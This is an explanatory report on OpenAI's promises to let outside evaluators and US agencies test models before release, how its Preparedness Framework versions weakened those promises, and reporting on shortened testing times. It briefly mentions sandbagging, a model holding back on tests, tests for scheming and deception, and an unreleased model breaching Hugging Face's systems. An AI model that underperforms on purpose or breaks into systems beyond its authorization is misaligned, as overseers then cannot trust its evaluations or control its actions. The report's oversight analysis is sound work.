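# OpenAI's commitments on outside testing before release, and the criticism of its testing timelines

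## What outside testing before release is, and what OpenAI promised the US government

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. It also lets some outside organizations run their own tests before release, and since 2023 it has made public promises about doing so, several of them to the US government. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the time for testing had shrunk from months to days. Whether OpenAI broke its promises depends on their wording, which is narrower than some of the news coverage suggested.

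### What an external evaluator does

A developer trains a large model over weeks or months and saves versions of it, called checkpoints, along the way. After the main training, the developer usually trains the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, and adds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous questions. This work can go on until shortly before release, so outsiders often test a model that is still changing.

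An external evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests a model with its own methods. OpenAI's main external evaluators are METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, and two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). US AISI is part of the Commerce Department, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. UK AISI became the AI Security Institute the same year. Pre-deployment access means that evaluators can use a model before its release.

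The evaluator starts with a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network. It connects the model to a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, then runs many attempts and reads through what the model did. Early results tend to understate what the model can do, because it may fail due to a clumsy prompt or a broken tool in the scaffold. A failed task is therefore weak evidence of a model's limits unless somebody has tried hard to make the model succeed. Evaluators spend much of their time on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or further training.

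The evaluator then reports to the developer, who decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises the leadership on release, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the tests and safeguards in a system card, a report released with the model.

### Four things that "access" can mean

The press has mostly written about the time allowed for testing. In three days an evaluator can run the tests it has already built, but it has little chance to repair a scaffold that doesn't suit the new model or to follow up a strange result. When testing ends also matters, because findings that arrive the night before a launch are unlikely to change it.

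The value of outside testing also depends on which checkpoint, or version of the model, evaluators receive. An evaluator could spend a month testing a version that the developer then trains further, in which case the results describe a model that the public never uses. Starting access earlier gives evaluators more time, but it also means the model can change more before release.

Safeguards also complicate testing, because a model that refuses questions about weapons will score badly on a weapons test however much it knows. A thorough test would use both a version trained to refuse less, with its filters off, to measure the underlying ability, and a version with all safeguards on, to find out whether they hold.

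The last item is information about the model: how the developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found, and whether the evaluator can read the model's step-by-step reasoning. Without some of this, an evaluator will find it hard to tell a model that can't do a task from one that is holding back, or a model that solved a problem from one that saw the answer in training.

A developer can be generous on one of these and stingy on the rest, and still truthfully call the result "early access."

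### The White House commitments of July 2023

OpenAI made its first promises to the US government about outside testing before release in July 2023, when President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, and OpenAI posted the same text on its site in *Moving AI governance forward*. The think tank CNAS (2023) annotated the announcement.

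The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming," which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. The testing would cover areas including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the ability of models to copy themselves. For "all major public releases" of models within scope, the companies would draw on "independent domain experts," but they did not say how long the experts would have or what they would see. The expectation that outside testing happens before release comes from the introduction, where the White House described a duty to make products safe before the public gets them and counted external testing as part of that duty. The numbered commitment does not specify this timing.

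Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier," which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case nearly every major model OpenAI has released since is in scope. It could also mean the time of each release, in which case the commitments cover only models more powerful than everything already on the market, and not a model that is only cheaper or equally powerful.

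The companies promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and to engage closely with governments "as appropriate," which could include telling officials what a test had found. None of the eight commitments gives a government agency access to an unreleased model. The companies also agreed to publish reports on significant new models within scope, including the safety evaluations they had run. They intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Michael Depp, a researcher at CNAS, said at the time that the administration's work on AI safety had been mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would take an act of Congress.

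### The senators' question and Altman's answer

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." On July 22, five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which they asked twelve questions and requested answers by August 13 (U.S. Senate, 2024).

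In their ninth question, the senators asked whether OpenAI would commit to making "its next foundation model available to U.S. Government agencies" for "pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment." (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company builds its products.) Separately, in question seven, they asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and in question twelve they asked for documents showing how it planned to meet the White House commitments. So the senators appear to have seen government testing as something new that OpenAI had not yet promised.

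OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in writing. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* quotes him as saying the company is dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process." According to VentureBeat's article *Sam Altman*, Kwon also mentioned a partnership with US AISI on safe model releases.

Altman then wrote on X on August 1, 2024, that OpenAI's team "has been working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement." Under it, OpenAI "would provide early access to our next foundation model" to "push forward the science of AI evaluations." Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces the post, and the news report *OpenAI open to federal safety testing* quotes the sentence about the agreement in full.

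Much of the later argument rests on this sentence. Altman was describing a negotiation, and the institute would get access only if the talks succeeded. Neowin's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reveals a new plan* reflected this condition with the phrase "if and when it's launched." The offer covered one model, which Altman did not name. He used the senators' phrase "next foundation model," but they had wanted the agencies to review and assess the model, while he offered joint research on how to evaluate models in general. "Early" could mean two months or two days. Altman did not say which checkpoint the institute would get, whether the safeguards would be off, what OpenAI would tell it about the model, or what would happen if it found something alarming. Nothing in the post gave the institute power to delay a release.

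Altman didn't write that OpenAI's next model would have to pass a government inspection. VentureBeat wrote that the model "will first go to the U.S. government for safety checks," which sounds like such an inspection, but the same article noted how little detail Altman had given.

### The agreement of August 29, 2024

Four weeks later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, announced that the institute had signed matching agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each was a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release."

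This went further than Altman's post. It covered a continuing series of models instead of one unnamed model, extended access past release, and had broader purposes. Besides researching how to evaluate capabilities and risks, the two sides would study ways to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements." The two institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly. OpenAI already had a similar arrangement with the British government, as VentureBeat had noted at the start of the month.

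But NIST announced no minimum testing period and did not say who decides whether a new model is "major." It also did not mention checkpoints or safeguards, or say whether OpenAI had to wait for the institute's feedback or act on it. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that a memorandum of this kind is not legally binding. If OpenAI had handed over a model the day before launch, the institute could have complained but would have had little basis to sue. Outsiders can use the announcement to check whether the institute got a model before release, but it is harder to judge whether the institute got it early enough, because the public terms set no standard for that.

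### The renegotiated agreement

The agreement remained in place after the administration changed and the institute was renamed. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said CAISI's earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name OpenAI in the announcement, but a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

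The terms of OpenAI's updated agreement have to be inferred from NIST's description of all of CAISI's agreements with developers. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and do other research. Staff from other agencies may take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and testing can take place in classified settings. At the time of NIST's description, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That count covers all developers, and NIST did not say how many of the models were OpenAI's.

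NIST also newly disclosed that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the center can often measure what a model can do, not just what it does with its safeguards fully in place. NIST did not say that developers always do this, and it again gave no breakdown by company and no number of days for testing.

The emphasis also changed. In 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of advancing "the science of AI safety." By 2026 the stated aims were national security, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of "the state of international AI competition," and NIST no longer mentioned the British institute.

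### A number of days, and some pressure

The US government first specified a length of access a month later, on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, he directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get them. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

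Thirty days is the maximum, though, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the wording. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may come before the public launch. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, so a model that raised concerns only about biology might not be covered. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license or preclearance.

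The framework still gave the government no formal power over releases, but two events that same month suggested that it could influence access to models in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut the models down for everyone until the two sides reached a settlement. On June 26, after talks with the administration, OpenAI restricted who could use GPT-5.6, which it had just released. Both accounts come from a second U.S. Senate letter (2026), which five senators sent to the administration on August 3. Mark Warner signed both this letter and the 2024 one. The senators did not claim that officials had ordered OpenAI to act. They asked who makes such decisions, under what legal authority, and whether independent experts could take part in the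 benchmarking.

The framework would answer some of this, and may include any commitments OpenAI has now made on timing, but the public can't read it. OpenAI was among the companies that reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4, and Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The White House finalized the text that month and had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

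At the end of September, OpenAI and five other companies signed another pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," at the White House. It provides for independent audits and for a board-level committee to review reports on each company's internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding," and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

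CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November the Associated Press reported in *AP sources* (2026), a story carried by PBS News, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

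## What OpenAI's written policies say about outside evaluation

The public parts of OpenAI's agreements with the US government set no minimum time for testing, so the other place to look for one is the company's own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was its first policy on testing models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), or version 2, replaced it on April 15, 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and explains how the company meets new rules in California and the European Union. These are the main clauses on outside evaluation:

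| Clause | Wording | Trigger | Who decides | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta, audits | Evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties" | A schedule from the Safety Advisory Group, or a request from leadership or the board | Leadership, on the group's advice; the board can overrule | None |
| OpenAI beta, access | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Model releases | As above | None |
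| OpenAI version 2, capabilities | OpenAI "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models" | OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and outside testing is "available and feasible" | OpenAI; leadership has the final say | None |
| OpenAI version 2, safeguards | OpenAI "will work with third parties to evaluate safeguards" | OpenAI judges that a release warrants it, and good testers are available | OpenAI; leadership has the final say | None |
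| OpenAI version 2, expert opinion | The group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | The group's own choice | Safety Advisory Group | None |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | None stated | OpenAI | None |

The last column is the same in every row. None of these clauses would entitle an evaluator who got a model for three days to more time. The bigger change over the years is in how firmly OpenAI committed to involving outsiders at all.

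### The audit promise of 2023

Under the beta, OpenAI rated each model's risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recorded the model's ratings with and without safeguards on a "Scorecard." OpenAI promised that outsiders would audit the evaluations behind the Scorecard "to ensure accurate reporting of results."

An auditor could do this either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methodology. Reproducing a result usually requires using the model, but a reviewer could assess the methodology just by reading OpenAI's test scripts and scoring rules. So in the beta, OpenAI promised a check on its own tests, which is different from letting METR or a government institute run tests of its own.

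The clause also left the timing open, so the Safety Advisory Group could have chosen annual audits, and OpenAI could have released several models between them. The word "will" was also a weaker commitment than it looks, because audits went through the same process as other decisions. The group's chair made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided, and the board could overrule the leadership.

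The beta ends with two hypothetical cases that are more specific. In one, a newly trained model turns out to be dangerously persuasive. OpenAI adds safeguards, its staff find that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level, and an outside audit confirms this before release. In the other, a model has dangerous hacking abilities, and an audit takes place before OpenAI develops it further. So OpenAI pictured audits as a step before release, at least for risky models. But both times it added a condition in brackets, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found."

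OpenAI made a separate, shorter promise about access. It did not say which governments or researchers would get access to its models, or whether they would get it before release or only afterward.

### Two kinds of test in version 2

Version 2 of the framework divides capability tests into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives." Scalable evaluations are automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability that is hard to measure directly. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, which is the score that would suggest a model has reached a dangerous level. Every model the framework covers goes through these tests before release.

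Deep dives check whether the automated tests got the right answer. They are slower than those tests and involve more people, and OpenAI runs them when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. A deep dive may include experts attacking the model, laboratory studies in biology, or tests by independent evaluators. Because outside testing is optional, OpenAI could run a deep dive entirely with its own staff.

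OpenAI justified the split by saying it was releasing models more often, because advances in reasoning had made it possible to improve a model without a major new training run. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement, said its automated tests could "keep up with this faster cadence" while expert-led deep dives continued. That is a reasonable argument against running slow tests on every model, since a laboratory study with human volunteers can take months and a company that releases a model every few weeks can't run one each time. But it doesn't explain why a short outside test of each major model would be impractical.

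The promise about outside evaluators follows from this split. It applies only if "we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing," and even then OpenAI will work with third parties only "when available and feasible." The condition about finding auditors, which was in brackets in the beta, became part of the rule in this version.

Version 2 improves on the beta by adding a clause on outsiders testing whether safeguards hold. OpenAI says it may use this testing in particular for models above its "High" threshold. (High means that a model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon.) But version 2 drops the general promise to have the company's evaluations audited and the promise of government access. OpenAI may have thought the promise of government access unnecessary, since by then it had a separate agreement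 with US AISI.

### What the change log leaves out

Version 2 comes with a log of twelve changes. The tenth is that OpenAI would "deprioritize safety drills," the practice emergencies it had planned to hold at least once a year. In the beta, OpenAI had listed three measures under "Accountability": audits, external access and safety drills. Audits and external access don't appear in the log.

The log comes closest to mentioning the change in outside audits in its sixth item, where OpenAI explains that deep dives "may include consultation with human experts." The twelfth item, on governance, describes only the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership. OpenAI introduced the list as "key changes," so it didn't claim to be complete. Still, replacing a general promise of outside audits with a conditional one seems at least as important as dropping the drills, and a reader who relied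 on the log would have missed it.

Version 2 also changed the Tracked Categories, the risks to which the clause on outside capability testing applies. There are three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The beta had also tracked "model autonomy" as a whole. In version 2, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but moved long-range autonomy to a list of Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long and harmful series of actions without human direction. The Research Categories also include "sandbagging," where a model does worse on a test than it could.

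Much of METR's work on long tasks therefore falls outside the clause. OpenAI said it would study the Research Categories with outside experts, but did not promise to have outsiders test each model for them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected more broadly that the framework only applies to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure.

OpenAI has gone further than the clause requires. In a description of its work with outside testers, it said it had supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the outside tests it arranged included long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and offensive hacking. But OpenAI described these tests as a supplement to the evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, so it could skip them for its next model without violating its policy.

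### A release with no outside test

Suppose OpenAI trains a new model and plans to sell access to it. The company has decided in advance that a score of 60 percent on an automated hacking test would suggest High capability, and the model scores 45. (The numbers are invented. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, OpenAI put almost nothing about the tests themselves in the framework, so readers have to look in the system cards.)

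This is what happens under version 2:

1. OpenAI runs the automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best scaffold it has.
2. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.
3. Since the score is below the indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model isn't dangerous enough to count as High and "recommend no further action."
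4. Nobody has asked for deeper testing, so the clause on outside evaluators doesn't apply. The model doesn't need High-level safeguards either, which leaves little reason to bring in outsiders to test them.
5. The leadership approves the release, and OpenAI publishes its results and its reasons.

No outsider has tested the model, and OpenAI has followed its policy to the letter.

The 45 could be too low. A better scaffold might have produced a 70, and OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. Outside evaluators are useful for finding better scaffolds, but under version 2, OpenAI decides whether to bring them in mainly on the basis of the score that may be too low.

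OpenAI has some protection against this. The group can look at evidence besides the scores and can ask for a deep dive on any model, including one that fell just below a threshold. OpenAI can also set its thresholds low to leave a margin for error. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. But these protections all depend on people at OpenAI noticing that something might be wrong.

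Under the beta, the same model could also have gone on sale before any auditor saw it. But in the beta OpenAI had promised audits of its Scorecard evaluations in general, including those with reassuring results, so an auditor might eventually have found that the 45 was too low.

### Still version 2, with a rewrite on the way

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was revising the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there were early signs that another model, Astra, had reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking, called "Critical." OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. It also says the company intends "to involve external organizations," but not what those organizations would do. Axios'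 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document because models were reaching the critical thresholds it had imagined, mostly in 2023.

No version 3 seems to have appeared since. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, and linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2 when it mentioned the framework. In version 2, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again "before reaching such a level with any model." That forecast, which was not a promise, turned out wrong, at least judging by the published versions.

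The Hugging Face breach also points to a gap in the clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI ties that clause to "a deployment," but the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been deployed, so even a long testing period just before release would have come too late.

OpenAI has since written more about outside assessors, though not as part of the framework. In September it published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that one principle calls for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which reserves time for the developer rather than the assessors. In November the company started a pilot with four organizations, including METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for the pilot on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI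 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed because Altman had spoken of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of that pledge but welcomed the pilot and the choice of partners.

### The Frontier Governance Framework and the law

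The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy. The Frontier Governance Framework is the safety framework that OpenAI must publish under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

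The newer document covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while version 2 covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document's wording on outside evaluation is looser. OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, which "may include" independent evaluators or tests of safeguards for models near a new level of risk. It could also rely on commissioned reports or published research. OpenAI also lists outside evaluations among the extra evidence it considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't commit to getting any.

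That is probably enough to satisfy California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, and it sets no testing period. It does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a good reason to write "may" instead of "will." If OpenAI had included its 2023 audit promise in this document, California could have enforced it.

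The European Code, which OpenAI has signed, is stricter. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own testing. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, and for a company that looked for qualified evaluators early on but could not appoint any. The second exception resembles the condition in OpenAI's beta, but it requires the company to have searched. The Code also calls for evaluators to have adequate time, though it sets no single minimum for all cases.

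"May solicit" is weaker than this. But the public document is only a summary, and the full framework could contain a firmer commitment, so the wording doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking the Code. It is also normal for the industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body set up by leading AI companies, wrote that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

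### Asking for a law

OpenAI has asked the government to require more than the company promises in any of these policies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026, proposes a mandatory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them.

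The blueprint also brings back something like the audits of 2023. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year, this time to check whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether their internal controls worked. Between releases, assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine matters such as companies' security, the models they used only internally, and how much AI was speeding up its own development. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

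Under the proposal, CAISI could not "approve or block deployments," and Congress would set a deadline for its evaluation before release. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else it needed, the developer could release the model "without penalty." OpenAI did not suggest how long CAISI should have.

The first limit keeps responsibility with the developer, which knows the product best and would have to answer for any harm. It also means that the developer could release a model even if CAISI found something alarming. Publication would put some pressure on the company, which would have to explain publicly why it had ignored a warning. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognized evaluation, so a company that released an untested model could lose government customers.

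There is a good case for a deadline of some kind. Without one, a slow or understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely. It would then in effect be able to block releases, a power OpenAI says it should not have. An official who disliked a company could cause the same delay on purpose. A deadline would also give evaluators a known period in which to plan their work, which OpenAI's policies have never given them, provided developers could not release a model earlier just by saying they were in a hurry.

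The consequence of a missed deadline is harder to defend. The public would lose the protection of a test because the government had failed to pay for enough testers, most likely when several companies released models at once. The developer could also slow the work by handing over a model with broken tools, answering questions slowly, or replacing the checkpoint halfway through, and the clock would keep running. OpenAI seems aware of the staffing problem, since it wants Congress to fund CAISI properly and to make evaluations mandatory only once the center can handle them. Congress could address delays by the developer by starting the clock only when CAISI has a working model and the information it needs, and by restarting it if the developer makes a major change.

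OpenAI has repeated the request. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules. But OpenAI could adopt part of the blueprint without Congress by promising, in the next version of the Preparedness Framework, to give CAISI a fixed number of days with every major model and to publish CAISI's findings.

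## What insiders and testers told the press about shortened testing

OpenAI's policies never set a number of days for testing. The public learned about testing times from people who had worked on the tests and spoke to reporters, most of them anonymously. The best-known account is a Financial Times article of April 11, 2025. In July 2024, The Washington Post had published a similar article about an earlier model, and OpenAI confirmed that article's main claim.

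### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, released in 2023.

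Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quoted a person involved in testing o3, who said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Demand had grown since then and OpenAI wanted the model out faster, which this person called "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster." The article also quoted a person who knew about GPT-4's testing and thought OpenAI was "not prioritising public safety at all." City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke under his own name, pointed out that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do.

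The article is behind a paywall, so many people know it only from summaries, which disagree on some important details. Investing.com describes the eight sources as familiar with the matter, which could include people who had only heard about the deadlines. But JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNet article, describes all eight as staff or outside testers who themselves had "just days" for testing. City AM wrote that, according to some researchers, OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons risks. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes a narrower complaint about one demanding kind of test. The narrower version is more plausible, since OpenAI was still running other biological tests.

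The public might not have heard about the shortened testing without anonymous sources, since employees who talk to reporters risk their jobs. But readers can't tell how many of the eight worked at OpenAI, which models each of them had tested, or which tests OpenAI had shortened or dropped. The two widely repeated figures, six months and a few days, may also describe different things. Six months could be the whole period in which anyone tested GPT-4, while some testers got "less than a week" for o3. The many later articles, such as Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summarized the same reporting, so they didn't make it more certain.

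OpenAI's reply is better confirmation that testing had become shorter. The company said that automating some of its tests had allowed it to spend less time on them, but it disputed that testing had become worse.

### Whether a few days is too few

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and put safeguards in place.

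Automation is a reasonable answer to criticism of shorter testing when the tests already exist. A computer can run thousands of hacking exercises overnight, so those tests don't need six months. Automation is a weaker answer for dangers that nobody has written a test for yet. The person who knew about GPT-4's testing said some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Testers with less than a week would have missed them, unless they had learned from earlier models where to look.

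GPT-4 may be a poor baseline, though, because it was a new large model and its testers probably had to invent many of their methods. In 2025, OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm." If a new model is a modest improvement on one that testers know well, they can reuse their tools and concentrate on what has changed.

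OpenAI's staff had a head start on o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a web research tool that ran on an early version of the model. OpenAI ran Preparedness evaluations on the tool and then released it in February 2025, more than six weeks before the Financial Times article. But that early version was specialized for browsing, and outside groups that first saw o3 in April didn't have this head start.

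OpenAI's point about training also has a limitation, because a model that took little extra training can still be much more capable than the last one. The phrase "unlock new capabilities" suggests that OpenAI expected this. How long testers need depends more on how much a model's abilities have changed than on how much training it took.

Earlier testing and better forecasting can also make a short final window less risky. The evaluator METR recommended both "instead of more pre-deployment testing" in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), published three months before the Financial Times article. It reasoned that a powerful model can cause harm while a company is still developing it or using it internally. METR did not defend rushed tests, and within days of the article it said that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time."

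*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI has rushed tests to finish them before a launch it did not want to delay. If the company isn't going to delay, the post suggests that it leave a safety buffer by assuming a model is somewhat more capable than its scores indicate and having safeguards ready before the scores reach a dangerous level. Some testing could then continue after release.

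In the 2023 beta of the framework, OpenAI promised to spread out its own testing by running evaluations "before, during, and after training," and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. A company that did this would know a lot about a model by its final week. The published accounts of the article don't show how far OpenAI had done this for o3.

### Testing one version and releasing another

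A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that OpenAI often tested checkpoints and then kept working on the model before releasing it, which the former employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

OpenAI had at least disclosed the practice. Its *o3-mini System Card*, for a smaller model released in January 2025, lists a "near-final-checkpoint" among the versions tested. It also says that exact performance numbers for the public version may vary because of system updates, final parameters and other factors.

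Outsiders cannot easily judge whether two versions of a model are "nearly identical." The versions can share almost all of their training and still differ in how often they refuse a request or how well they use a tool, and a small difference matters more for a model close to a danger threshold. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by running its automated tests on both versions and publishing both sets of scores. Testing by human experts is harder to repeat in the last days before a launch, so the results are more likely to come from an older version.

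The beta called for testing checkpoints, and the earlier testing that METR wanted would be impossible without it. The danger is that nobody tests again after a significant change. Under version 2, OpenAI aims its tests at the "deployment candidate," the version it intends to release. But a model that it fine-tunes from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI judges that there is reason to believe the model's capabilities have increased significantly.

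### The promise to test fine-tuned models

The third complaint is the easiest to check because OpenAI had made a specific written promise. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of material. To find out how much a model could help with a biological weapon, testers would train a copy of it on specialized data, such as material on virology, and then test that copy. This costs much more than giving the ordinary model a list of questions, because it takes computing power to train the copy and expert help to build the data.

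In the beta, OpenAI said it wanted to measure the "worst known case." It would therefore test its base models with well-designed prompts and also test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place." (A misuse vector is a way of using the model to cause harm.)

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder cites the o3-mini system card, which reports that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gives no such results for newer models. If GPT-4o needed fine-tuning to succeed, a test of the ordinary model would have understated what it could be made to do, and the same could be true of its successors.

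Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, had made the case at more length in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI for being the only company to promise this kind of testing, but found little public evidence that it was keeping that promise. One reader, who had worked on an early team for such tests in 2022, replied that everyone there had expected fine-tuning to come eventually. Another objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model at launch, because people keep building better scaffolds for it afterward. Adler agreed that scaffolds matter, but said that companies sometimes have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

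OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no standard requirement for methods like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. That doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI had set the relevant standard in its own promise. The company also did not point to results for a fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini.

Four days after the article, OpenAI replaced the promise. In version 2, it relies on a model that rarely refuses requests and on good scaffolds. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how it might adapt a test to the access attackers will have: "doing finetuning if the weights will be released." (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train it further.) OpenAI must have been working on a revision of this length well before the article appeared, though the timing looks bad.

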